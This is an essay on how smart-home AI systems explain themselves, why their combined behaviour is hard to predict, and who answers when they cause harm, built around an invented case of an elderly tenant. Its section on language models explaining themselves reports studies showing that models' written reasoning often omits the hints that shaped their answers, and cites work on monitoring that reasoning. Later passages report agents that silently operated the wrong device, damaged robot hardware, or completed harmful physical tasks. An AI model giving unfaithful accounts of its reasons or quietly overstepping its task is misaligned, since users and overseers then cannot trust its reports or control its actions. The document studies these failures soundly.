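One correct explanation for why the sensor did not raise the alarm is that the thump was too quiet, since a loudness of 8 would have been enough. Another is that the movement resumed too soon, since a second minute of stillness would have brought the score to 10. The daughter learns far more from the second explanation, because it shows that the sensor may treat her father as unhurt if he drags himself across the floor towards the telephone. Whoever writes the explanation chooses which one she sees.

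This is harder with a learned model, which may use thousands of features of the sound. The smallest change that would have altered its output might be a slight difference in a hundred frequencies at once. That explanation would be accurate, but it wouldn't help the daughter. A supplier can limit the explanation to features people understand, such as loudness and stillness, but it then describes the model only approximately.

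Jessie Chen, one of the 32 experts behind the 2019 article, worked on explanations for people who supervise military robots. In 2014, her group at the US Army Research Laboratory published *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, which sets out three levels of information. The levels follow an older theory that people keep track of a changing situation by perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. Here are the three levels for the controller's decision to lower the heating at 11 p.m., again with invented figures.

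| Level | Question | What the display could show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the system doing? | Heating reduced. Target: 15 degrees in the hall until 6 a.m. |
| 2 | Why? | The landlord's night schedule, set to save fuel. It takes no account of illness. |
| 3 | What does it expect, and how sure is it? | Hall at 15 degrees by about 4 a.m. Bedroom probably 12 to 14 degrees. No sensor there, so this is a rough estimate. |

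The approval request on the daughter's phone, "Start saving mode?", doesn't reach even the first level. With all three levels, she could have seen that her father's bedroom might drop to 12 degrees, that the schedule didn't account for his pneumonia, and that nobody was measuring the temperature in that room. Knowing this, she might have rung the landlord that evening.

### Understanding, trust and better decisions

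People don't always need to understand how an AI system makes its decisions to intervene effectively, though Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that they do. A man who is cold can press a bedside button that restores the temperature to 20 degrees without knowing anything about schedules. But if he wants to prevent the same thing tomorrow, he needs the system's reason to know whether to complain to the landlord, the supplier or his daughter.

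Experiments on explanations measure at least three outcomes, and a gain in one may come with a loss in another. *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) reports a controlled study of understanding and trust with more than 200 participants. Participants saw examples of a system's inputs and outputs. Some received no explanation, while others received one that addressed one type of question, such as why the system had acted as it did or why it had not acted differently. The researchers then tested how well all the participants understood the system.

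Explanations of why the system had behaved in a certain way led to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust. Explanations of why it had not behaved in some other way led to lower understanding, though participants still performed adequately. Perhaps this is because a "why" answer gives the conditions that held, whereas a "why not" answer gives a condition that failed, and people have to work out the rule from it. The daughter could still have good reason to ask why nobody rang her, but the study suggests she might learn less about how the sensor works in general than if she had asked about an alarm it did raise.

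Trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone with five pages to copy ask to go first at a photocopier. About 60 per cent of people agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93 per cent did. The empty reason made no difference when the person had 20 pages, so people seem to listen more carefully when more is at stake. But most of a system's actions in a flat are small, and a message such as "Heating adjusted to optimise your comfort" could reassure the tenant in much the same way.

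An honest explanation can also make a good system look worse. Later experiments with context-aware applications found that explanations improved people's impressions of an application with high certainty, but harmed their impressions of one that behaved appropriately while showing low certainty. A supplier that wants satisfied customers therefore has a reason to leave out the uncertainty that Chen's third level requires, even though the tenant is better off with a lower opinion of the system if the sensor's readings really are uncertain.

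To support control, explanations must above all help people accept good actions and stop bad ones. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested Chen's three levels of transparency in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants acted as operators, each managing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a fallback. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with one block at each level. In three missions per block, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information such as the commander's intentions.

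Performance, trust and usability ratings rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. This is good evidence that the extra information can be worth providing. But the operators were sitting at a screen with nothing else to do, and an agent that errs in three missions out of eight keeps people alert. The father's assistant makes perhaps one serious mistake in 9,000 actions, usually while his daughter is at work or asleep.

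A larger set of experiments was less encouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a statistical model. Participants who saw a simple model with its workings on display were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at following them when that would have helped. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

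The two results may be consistent. In the military task, the operators had information that the agent had not used, and its explanation helped them notice this. In the price task, the workings mostly gave people more numbers to read. If this explains the different results, the most valuable line in the heating display is "It takes no account of illness", because the daughter knows that her father is ill and the controller has no information about it. A full explanation of how the controller calculates the cooling of the hall would probably distract her from that line. Nobody has shown this in a home, and it would be worth testing before suppliers add many explanations to their apps.

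People may not read the explanations anyway. In *Are Explanations Always Important?* (2012), Bunt, Lount and Lauzon had 14 people keep a diary for two weeks about the inexpensive intelligent software they used every day. The participants wanted an explanation in only 7 per cent of their entries. From this and related studies, the University of Manitoba group concludes that how useful explanations are depends heavily on the context and the individual user. A song recommendation rarely needs an explanation, and neither does a hall light that comes on when it should. It makes sense for a system to give such reasons on request, and to offer them unasked only when the action could do serious harm or the system has not accounted for something a person is likely to know.

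### Objections to transparency

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set out ten limits of transparency in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), and Stephanidis and colleagues take up several of them in their article. One limit is that people can see what a system does without understanding it. If the supplier published all 300 of the day's actions with the sensor readings behind each, the tenant would see everything but would probably understand less than he would from one sentence about the landlord's schedule. Ananny and Crawford add that an organisation can release so much that the important facts get lost among the trivial ones, and may do so on purpose.

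Stephanidis and colleagues look for a balance, since full transparency can overwhelm people and too little can make them lose trust in a system. The risk of overwhelming people is a good reason not to dump data on them, but a weak reason to withhold an explanation. Choosing what to show is also a form of power. An app could report every evening how much fuel the household has saved and never mention the temperature in the bedroom. The tenant needs a short explanation he can read, and somebody who does not work for the supplier needs access to the longer record it came from.

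Disclosure can also expose the people it is meant to protect. "The hall light came on because your father got up for the fourth time tonight" is a clear and accurate explanation, but it also reveals to the daughter a bladder problem that her father has kept to himself. The more closely an explanation fits one person's situation, the more it tends to reveal about them. Explanations can also help outsiders defeat a system. A burglar could crawl past an alarm after learning that it ignores anything below knee height to avoid reacting to a cat.

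The usual, and sound, reply is that different people should receive different explanations. The tenant can get the full reason, his daughter can get a note that the light is working, and an independent tester can be told in confidence about the alarm's blind spots. But the daughter then wouldn't learn that her father had made four trips to the bathroom in a night, which might have led her to call a doctor. As long as he is competent, he should decide what she sees, so he has to know what her app would show her.

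The most serious objection is that knowing a system's reasons changes little for people who cannot act on them. On the cold night, a screen by the tenant's bed could have shown him accurate information at all three levels of Chen's scheme, and he would still have had no way to turn up the heat. Transparency can even do harm if a landlord answers every complaint by pointing out that the schedule was on display all along.

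Still, people often need knowledge before they can get power. A daughter who can show that the schedule lowers the heating to 15 degrees has evidence to give the landlord, a housing officer or a court, whereas a complaint that the flat feels cold is easy to dismiss. But the evidence helps only if someone with authority has to respond, so a supplier that adds an explanation screen to a controller the tenant can't adjust has done only the easier half of the job.

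Explanations also go out of date. An explanation of the fall sensor that is accurate in March may be wrong in April if the supplier has updated the sensor, or if it has kept learning in a way nobody foresaw. Adding a date and version number to each explanation would take little effort.

### When a language model explains itself

Anybody can ask an AI agent for its reasons and get a fluent answer, but that answer may not describe what caused the action. Suppose the agent turns the heating down early one evening and, when the daughter asks why, replies that her father had mentioned feeling warm. A language model produced that reply as it produces any other text, by generating a plausible continuation of the conversation. Her father's remark may have been the cause, but the reply could have read exactly the same if the cause had been her own instruction to keep the bills low. Researchers call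 a stated reason faithful when it reflects what actually produced the result.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models that write out their reasoning before answering give a faithful account of how they reached the answer. They gave each model multiple-choice questions in two versions, one plain and one with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had evidently influenced it, and a faithful account would have mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

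In a simpler example from another Anthropic study that year, researchers traced the internal steps a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, used to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. It had learned to do arithmetic separately from learning to explain it, and its explanation came from what people write about sums.

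People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but none of them named its position as a reason. So it would be unfair to expect software to have self-knowledge that people lack. But the daughter has known her father for decades and can judge his explanations against how he usually behaves. A person who gives a reason also tends to feel bound by it the next time, whereas an agent's explanation does not constrain its later plans unless somebody turns it into a rule.

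Newer models have replaced both reasoning models in the hint experiment, so its percentages should not be read as rates for the assistants now on sale. Faithfulness varies with the model, its training and the task. Written reasoning tends to be more informative when a task is too hard to complete without working through the steps, but a model can easily use a hint in an exam question without writing anything about it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and many colleagues from several laboratories and institutes, called the chance to monitor such reasoning valuable but fragile, since later changes in training could make it less revealing. That is still a fair description, and an agent's written account of its reasons is worth reading but does not prove what those reasons were.

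A supplier can check a stated reason the way it would test for tracking, by rerunning the evening many times in a simulation with and without the father's remark about feeling warm. If the agent turned the heating down in 18 of 20 runs with the remark and in 17 of 20 without it, the remark hardly mattered, whatever the agent told the daughter. She can't run this test from her phone, so she depends on the supplier to run it and publish the results.

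Reasons are easier to establish when the agent has written a fixed rule for the platform to run. The app can then show the rule and the reading that triggered it, and these did cause the action. Why the agent wrote the rule is still uncertain, but the daughter can read it and delete it if she disagrees.

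## Why smart ecosystems are hard to predict

A system is unpredictable if people cannot foresee its behaviour in the detail that matters. This is a separate fault from opacity. Learned models often have both, but a system can have either one alone. For example, the tenant may have an accurate explanation of what the fall sensor did last night and still not know what it will do tonight.

Suppose an old sealed timer runs the tenant's hot-water tank. The manufacturer never published the circuit and nobody in the building can explain it, but the timer has heated the water at six every morning for 15 years, so the tenant can predict what it will do. The daughter can read every automation rule on her phone in plain English, yet she may not be able to predict what the rules will do together on a cold night.

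Publishing the timer's circuit diagram would make the timer less opaque, but the tenant could plan his bath just as well without the diagram. Explaining the daughter's rules one at a time would not show her how they combine. She also does not need to foresee everything. She can ignore the exact minute the boiler fires if she can count on the bedroom staying above 18 degrees.

### Software that changes after installation

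Suppose a fall sensor's alarm threshold starts at 10, and its software adds 0.2 each time the tenant dismisses a false alarm. After ten dismissals the threshold is 12, so a fall that scores 11 would no longer bring help. The same fall would still set off an identical sensor whose owner has never dismissed an alarm.

Although nothing about this sensor is secret, the supplier cannot know in March how it will behave in June without forecasting how often the tenant will drop a book and press "dismiss". Stephanidis and colleagues warn that existing software testing methods are inadequate for autonomous systems, mainly because a system's behaviour depends on what it has learned as well as on its design. The factory's test report describes the sensor with a threshold of ten, but the threshold on the tenant's sensor has since changed.

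### Sensible rules that combine badly

Other surprises occur without any learning. Suppose the tenant's daughter writes a rule that runs the electric heater in his living room whenever his bedroom is below 18 degrees at night. Last July she wrote another rule that opens the motorised living-room window when that room passes 25 degrees. One January night the bedroom door is shut, so the bedroom stays cold and the heater runs for hours. The living room passes 25 degrees, and the window opens at 2 a.m. If the flat is on the ground floor, anyone on the pavement can now climb in, even though the app correctly shows that the front door is locked.

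Each rule is reasonable, and neither mentions security. Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, describe a similar pair in which the open window cools the room and restarts the heater, so the two keep counteracting each other. They distinguish such conflicts, which arise through changes to the air or light in a room, from plain contradictions, which software can find by comparing the text of the rules. To detect the conflict between the heater and the window, software also needs to know that heaters warm rooms.

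Some conflicts depend on where devices are placed or how somebody has wired them. In another of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner crosses the entrance hall and triggers the motion sensor. One rule treats this motion as a sign that somebody is home, and another unlocks the front door in the daytime when somebody is home. As a result, the vacuum cleaner causes the door to unlock while the flat is empty.

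Delays also make smart ecosystems harder to predict. *TAPInspector* (Yu and Liu, 2021) describes a delayed rule that switches on a curling iron after its owner comes home. If she leaves again within ten minutes, the iron comes on in an empty house. Platforms add their own delays. IFTTT, a service that links devices and apps through rules, usually took a minute or two to check for a trigger, and sometimes 15.

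Trying every combination beforehand would catch many of these problems, but the number of combinations grows too fast. Twenty devices that are each either on or off form

20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs.

Each pair has four settings, so somebody could try all 760 in under 13 minutes at one a second. But the 20 devices together have

2²⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states,

which would take about 12 days at the same speed. Thirty devices have about 1.07 billion joint states, and testing them would take about 34 years. One second per state is also optimistic, since a heater may need an hour to warm a room, and the order in which the devices switch can matter too.

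Researchers therefore search by computer, often with a technique called model checking. They describe the home as a set of states and the moves between them, write down a property such as "the door never unlocks while nobody is home", and have a program look for any sequence of moves that breaks it. *IoTSan* (2018) checked 150 apps for Samsung's SmartThings, in 76 configurations, against 45 common-sense safety properties and found 147 violations. Interactions between apps caused 135 of them, and failed devices or lost messages caused the other 12. One violation required four apps to interact, so testing the apps only in pairs would have missed it.

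Ding and Hu (2018), in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, looked for links that run through the physical surroundings. They found 162 hidden chains in 185 official SmartThings apps and judged 37 of them highly risky. Yu and Liu searched 1,108 apps from SmartThings and IFTTT, allowing for delays and for rules that run simultaneously, and found 533 violations.

These counts cover what could go wrong if somebody installed the apps together, but no household installs a whole app store. Many of these interactions may never happen in a given home, because the heater is too far from the window or too weak to trip the rule. *IoTSafe* describes a method that combines analysis of the apps with tests on running devices. The method identified 39 real physical interactions among 130 potential ones, or 30 per cent. So there is good evidence that readable rules can combine dangerously,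 but we can't tell much from these counts about how often that has led to a burglary or a fire.

Language models may help find conflicts, though they need more than the text of the rules. Marghalani and colleagues tested one on 203 rules in a controlled testbed of 70 apartments. They measured its performance with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool misses conflicts or reports false ones. The model scored 0.59 on its own and 0.79 with a map of which devices affect which sensors and rooms. Adding a few worked examples raised the score to 0.95. The map seems to matter most, and in an ordinary home someone would have to draw it and update it whenever a device moved.

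### Conditions nobody tested

A device can also work well for years and then meet conditions that nobody tested. Suppose the supplier trained its fall detector on recordings of people falling onto wooden floors, and the daughter buys her father a thick rug so that a fall will hurt him less. The software and rules haven't changed, but a fall onto the rug may be too quiet for the detector to pick up. The sealed timer has the same weakness, because working reliably every morning for 15 years doesn't show what it will do after a power cut.

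Unusual conditions are hard to prepare for partly because records of them are scarce. In *SmartBench*, Zou, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice faults in a home, such as a kitchen tap that has run for hours or a lock that is open while everybody is out. Collecting real faults would have been costly, so they made 15 kinds by editing or adding to records of normal life. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 66.1 per cent accuracy on faults visible in a single snapshot and 57.8 per cent on those visible only in a sequence of events.

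Newer models may well do better. But the test covers only faults that the researchers thought of, and a supplier's own test suite has the same limit, so even a perfect score would not show what happens with the rug.

### Agents that choose their own steps

The supplier of an AI agent doesn't know in advance which steps to test, because the agent picks them after it receives the request. Researchers instead give agents many requests in simulated homes and count how often the result is right.

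*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tested 13 language models on 1,100 tasks. When a task involved operating devices, a model passed only if the right devices ended up in the right state and all the others stayed unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, averaging 85.2 per cent when it had to look up the state of the home itself. It scored 94 per cent on simple commands but only 64 per cent on setting up automations. A household that gave it ten requests of the benchmark's average difficulty could expect one or two to fail.

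The models succeeded less often in larger homes. Given a full summary of the home at the start, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time in small homes, which averaged 5.5 devices, and 83.8 per cent of the time in a home with 135 devices.

Longer plans also leave more room for error. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get every step of a ten-step plan right only about 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰).

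Automations are probably difficult because the agent finds out about its mistakes too late to correct them. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 600 tasks. An agent that sends a lamp an invalid command gets an error message and can try again, and more than 40 per cent of successful direct-control attempts included such a recovery. When the agent schedules the lamp for later, the platform confirms only that it has stored the schedule. GPT-5.1, the best model in the study, carried out 86 per cent of feasible direct commands but only 56 to 72 per cent of feasible scheduling requests.

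Scores depend heavily on the test. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) reports that the best model scored 38 per cent in the hardest category of *HomeBench* (2025), where one request involves several devices. A request passes only if every operation in it succeeds. All these figures come from simulated homes and from models that already have successors, so they are a poor guide to the exact failure rate of an assistant on sale now. Agents do well on explicit commands and worse on schedules, vague requests and crowded homes, and this pattern is more likely to last than the exact scores.

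An agent can also do something dangerous while completing its task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the physical world, describes a safety test of robot-control software in simulation. Programs that succeeded at more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks were still unsafe in 18 to 28 per cent of their runs. A supplier that advertises only the success rate would not disclose these unsafe runs.

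The same paper reports a 2026 case in which an agent went well beyond its job. Researchers were letting a leading AI model steer a robot's gripper directly, and they stopped the tests on real robots after its unsafe actions damaged hardware, which was presumably not part of any task. The case applies only partly to household systems. Almost any movement of a robot arm can break something, whereas a thermostat accepts only a few commands and a boiler has its own cut-off. On the other hand, the researchers were there to stop the robot, but nobody is watching in the flat at 3 a.m. We also can't tell from one incident how often such things happen.

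Seo and colleagues simulated a milder case that is more relevant to the home. They asked GPT-4.1 to warm a kitchen with a heat pump that did not exist. The model operated the living room heat pump instead of reporting the problem. In the flat, a system that made a similar substitution could open the window.

### What a supplier can still promise

A supplier can guarantee some things about a smart home even when it cannot forecast the home's exact behaviour. Similarly, nobody can predict which floor a lift will be on at four o'clock, but its engineers can guarantee that the doors will not open between floors. Engineers call a guarantee that something bad will never happen a safety property, and a guarantee that something good will eventually happen a liveness property. Yu and Liu check for both. A home needs both, because a heater that never comes on satisfies every rule about overheating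 but never warms the home.

The simplest way to keep such a promise is to limit what an agent may do, provided the limits are narrow enough. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez present the restricted set of tools they gave their agents as a guardrail. Yet they chose it over Home Assistant's standard interface for language models because that interface excluded all administrative tasks and they wanted the agents to have more autonomy. That makes sense in a laboratory, but a household told that its system has a guardrail should still ask what the agents are allowed to do.

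Limits should apply to results as well as commands. An agent forbidden to unlock the front door may still be allowed to start the vacuum cleaner, which unlocks the door in the home that Marghalani and colleagues describe. The rule "The door stays locked while nobody is home" covers both ways of unlocking it. Celik, Tan and McDaniel built IoTGuard, which monitors apps as they run and enforces policies against unsafe states. *IoTSafe* also predicts dangerous states that develop gradually, so that it can block them in time. In the flat, such a system could predict that the living room would reach 25 degrees and then keep the window shut.

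A limit on results also stops slow drift. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that an agent's actions can add up to serious harm even if each one matters little. Suppose an agent told to save money lowers the bedroom temperature by half a degree a week. No single change would worry anybody, but after eight weeks the room has gone from 20 degrees to 16. A minimum of 18 degrees would stop the decline after the fourth week.

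Checks before acting work better when they come from outside the agent. When Seo and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to review and correct its own schedules, it recovered from at most 18.5 per cent of its failures in any category. When the system immediately reported failed commands, it recovered from between 55 and 67 per cent. They suggest that agents could test a plan in a sped-up simulation before using it in a real home. This would probably catch a miscalculated time, but it would catch the problem with the vacuum cleaner only if somebody had included the hall sensor in the simulation.

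A supplier also should not rely on the model to refuse a dangerous request. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports a small trial in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, controlled a physical arm and completed the harmful outcome in all five tasks. The researchers ran each task only once, so the trial cannot show how often this would happen, but it is reason enough to use separate software to check for dangerous requests.

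When a check fails or a device loses contact, the system needs to fall back to a safe state, which is not always "off". The gas valve should close, the heating should hold 18 degrees, and the front door should open from the inside by hand whatever the software is doing. One safeguard can also defeat another. Ozmen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*, describe one app that turns on the lights when it detects smoke and another that locks the door when the lights come on. Yu and Liu describe a rule that cuts the power to an outlet when consumption is too high. If that outlet powers a sprinkler valve, the sprinkler may fail in a fire. Designers therefore have to rank the dangers, and escaping a fire should come before keeping out a burglar.

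Staged updates limit how many homes a mistake can reach. Suppose a new version of the fall detector causes a serious fault in one home in 1,000 each month. If the supplier first installs it in 300 homes, the chance of seeing the fault there within a month is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26.

With 3,000 homes the chance rises to about 95 per cent. A month without problems in 300 homes is therefore weak evidence that the update is safe, although a more widespread fault, affecting one home in ten, would almost certainly show up before it reached everybody. The supplier also has to keep the old version ready to go back to. Who pays for harm in the meantime is a question of liability.

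Software that learns in the home needs the same caution, because each home in effect gets its own update. A supplier could borrow the design of *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), in which household agents first gather experience from 269 harmless tasks and then face 269 hazardous ones. Running the hazardous tasks both before and after the learning would show whether ordinary experience had made the agent less careful. For the fall sensor, the supplier could more simply cap the threshold at, say, 10.5, no matter how many alarms the tenant dismisses.

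Monitoring has to cover what the limits and tests miss. Baum and colleagues propose that the person responsible for an agent should set its rules and limits before it starts, decide when it must stop and ask, and afterwards inspect what it did and revise the rules. They note that this can fail because the person may forget a condition, the software may encode it wrongly, the agent may not comply, or nobody may read the log. Their case is philosophical and still needs testing with real households, where an unread log seems the most likely failure.

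### Prohibition or bounded use

In 2019, Stephanidis and colleagues wrote only that one could argue for a ban in safety-critical situations, depending on the application. They also recommended that designers build advanced systems from techniques they already know to be safe, and do so as early as possible.

A ban has advantages. A bad update could kill someone before the supplier withdraws it. An inspector can also check fairly easily whether a device contains software that rewrites itself, but showing that its limits hold in every home is much harder, as the calculation for 30 devices suggests. And a firm that must prove its own product safe enough has an interest in concluding that it is.

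But the ban, if read broadly, would also remove the learned fall detector. The traditional alternative is a pull cord, which an unconscious man cannot pull, and a detector that misses some falls is still better than none. The ban would also not affect the heater and the window, because anybody could read their rules. Safety-critical uses are also hard to identify in advance. The heating in the flat was a matter of comfort until the tenant caught pneumonia. This is one reason to define a moral operational design domain by circumstances as well as by type of device.

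A narrower prohibition looks more defensible. It would let software whose behaviour nobody can forecast add protection but never remove it. The fall detector could call for help but not disable the pull cord. An agent could choose any temperature within its permitted range but not change the range. The supplier would have to state each limit and show that it holds when the network is down, a sensor is wrong or the agent misreads a request. If the supplier cannot show this, the group's broader prohibition should apply.

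Some attractive uses would fail that test today. For example, it would help if an agent could open the front door to an ambulance crew after someone has a fall. To allow this safely, somebody would have to write a limit that software could apply reliably, even at night, to tell a paramedic from a burglar posing as one. Until somebody can, a key safe by the door, whose code the ambulance service holds, is the better solution.

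## Who answers when a smart ecosystem causes harm

Staged updates limit how many homes a fault reaches, but the fault can still hurt someone in one of them. In this invented case, the tenant's assistant receives an update on a Tuesday. On Thursday at 10:41 p.m. he gets up, falls beside his bed, breaks his hip and lies still because moving hurts. The bedroom sensor detects a thump and then a motionless body, the assistant classifies him as asleep, and nobody gets an alert. His daughter's app shows "sleeping" until a neighbour finds him at eight the next morning.

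One company supplies the sensor. Another supplies the assistant, runs the platform, and rents a model from a third company to interpret the sensor's readings. The last column of the table lists ordinary duties of care and leaves out statutes for now.

| Party | Knew | Could change | Ought to have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor maker | From some positions, the sensor cannot tell a low bed from the floor | The design and the fitting instructions | Warned buyers clearly |
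| Platform | Its tests of the update included few people who lay still after falling | Which version to install, and when | Tested more, and kept the old version ready |
| Model provider | The new version labels still bodies as asleep more often | The model and its release notes | Told the platform |
| Landlord | He had moved the sensor to another wall while painting | The sensor's position | Followed the instructions, or asked someone to check it |
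| Daughter | Her father had been dizzy that week | The alert settings, and whether to ring him | Looked in on him as she had promised |
| Tenant | He had fallen | Nothing, once he was on the floor | Nothing that he left undone |

The assistant failed to send an alert because the sensor had been moved and the model had been updated. Neither change alone would have prevented the alert, and nobody knew about both.

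### Is anybody responsible?

Some philosophers fear that nobody is responsible in cases like this. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act on them. With ordinary products, the instructions determine who had control. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

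A machine that keeps learning fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Engineers cannot remove such errors either, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concluded that society must either do without learning machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

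Matthias conceded in a footnote that the maker might still answer for selling such lifts without a proper warning. In the case of the flat, that concession matters more than his main argument. Somebody at the platform company chose to install a new version of the assistant on Tuesday, after little testing; the assistant did not teach itself anything in the bedroom. That person could have foreseen falls like this one, though not this particular fall. The fall sensor whose threshold rises with every dismissed alarm is closer to Matthias's lifts, but even there somebody decided not to cap the threshold.

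In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame because everyone has a legitimate excuse. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and bureaucracies and large companies produced such cases long before AI. Here the landlord can say that the installation instructions were vague, and the model provider can say that it does not make fall alarms. If such excuses become routine, people have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to get compensation.

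People can owe an explanation without deserving blame, as when a friend asks why they were late. A gap in moral accountability opens when the people who build or use a system cannot explain it to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a software-generated diagnosis to a patient. The platform's support staff are in the same position if the daughter asks why nobody called her and they can see only the word "asleep".

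If the city's care service had supplied the assistant, the tenant could also expect answers as a citizen. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use Mark Bovens's definition of public accountability, under which an official must explain and justify his conduct to a forum that can question and judge him, and may face consequences. A care worker who decided how often to visit could answer for that decision in this way. When software makes such decisions, much of the discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms, whose work the public rarely sees.

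The gap in active responsibility arises before anyone gets hurt, when people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm or lack the skill or motivation to carry it out. A product manager might believe that her job is to give families undisturbed nights and that missed falls are the sensor maker's concern. An engineer she works with may recognise the duty but have only two days for testing. This gap probably contributed most to the tenant's injury, since better testing could have prevented the nine hours on the floor.

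According to *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on crisis management technology, a human who supervises in name only does not close these gaps. The daughter was such a supervisor on Thursday night, because her app showed only "sleeping".

### Too many responsible people

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, separates critics who doubt that technology creates such gaps from those who accept the gaps but see little to worry about. Simpson and Müller, whose 2016 argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, are in the second group. Bridges sometimes collapse through nobody's fault, and society accepts this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept learning machines on similar terms, if the failure rate is as low as technology allows and the risk to each individual is small.

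Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but they find this reply close to begging the question. Engineers know from long experience what reasonable care means for a bridge, but what it means for AI is the point in dispute. Somebody would have to decide whether a detector that misses five falls in 100 is good enough, and whether an update that makes it miss six is acceptable.

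Other critics deny that there is a gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates one. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage, arguing that current AI systems cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate them. This seems right about the software, but it does not show that any of those people knew enough to deserve blame.

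Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, avoids that problem by asking who must answer instead of who deserves blame. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. The parents may demand that he explain what happened, assure them that he took care and acknowledge his part. Kiener concludes that a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

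- the person caused it, or contributed to causing it;
- the person had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

The person need not have been at fault. On this test, the sensor maker, the platform and the model provider all owe the tenant an answer, and so does the landlord if moving the sensor gave him a duty to check it. Each of them can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. Kiener therefore thinks that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, and that the difficulty is handling it in practice.

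The account gives an odd result if the daughter's phone was switched off that night. An alert would not have reached her, so the phone alone could have prevented help from coming. But because the assistant sent no alert, the phone was what Kiener calls a pre-empted backup. It caused nothing, and she need not answer for it. If a court asks whether the tenant would have got help sooner had the assistant worked, it might find that he would not, and the companies could avoid paying because her phone was off.

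Kiener argues that his view best explains cases like the lorry driver's, but he does not claim to prove it. For the missed fall, his view is more convincing than the claim that there is a responsibility gap, because we can easily name people who should have been guarding against what happened. But "we did our best, and we failed" can be a sufficient answer in his sense, so the tenant could receive that answer from four parties and still have nobody to pay for his care.

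### When the nearest person takes the blame

Laypeople tend to spread responsibility across the people and machines involved, according to research by Noh cited in *The Accountability Horizon* (2026). News coverage and official statements often concentrate it instead. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examines the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

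Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made mistakes because the control room gave them wrong information. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the filters and told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. Elish calls people in the operators' position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, these people absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation.

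The daughter could easily end up in this position. Her app displayed "sleeping", much as the instruments at Three Mile Island showed a full tank, and the terms of service may describe her as the responsible carer. Blaming her would break Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority or ability.

The driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* was more at fault. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped (Insurance Journal, 2026). His Tesla Model S had Autopilot, which assists with steering and speed but requires the driver to supervise. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

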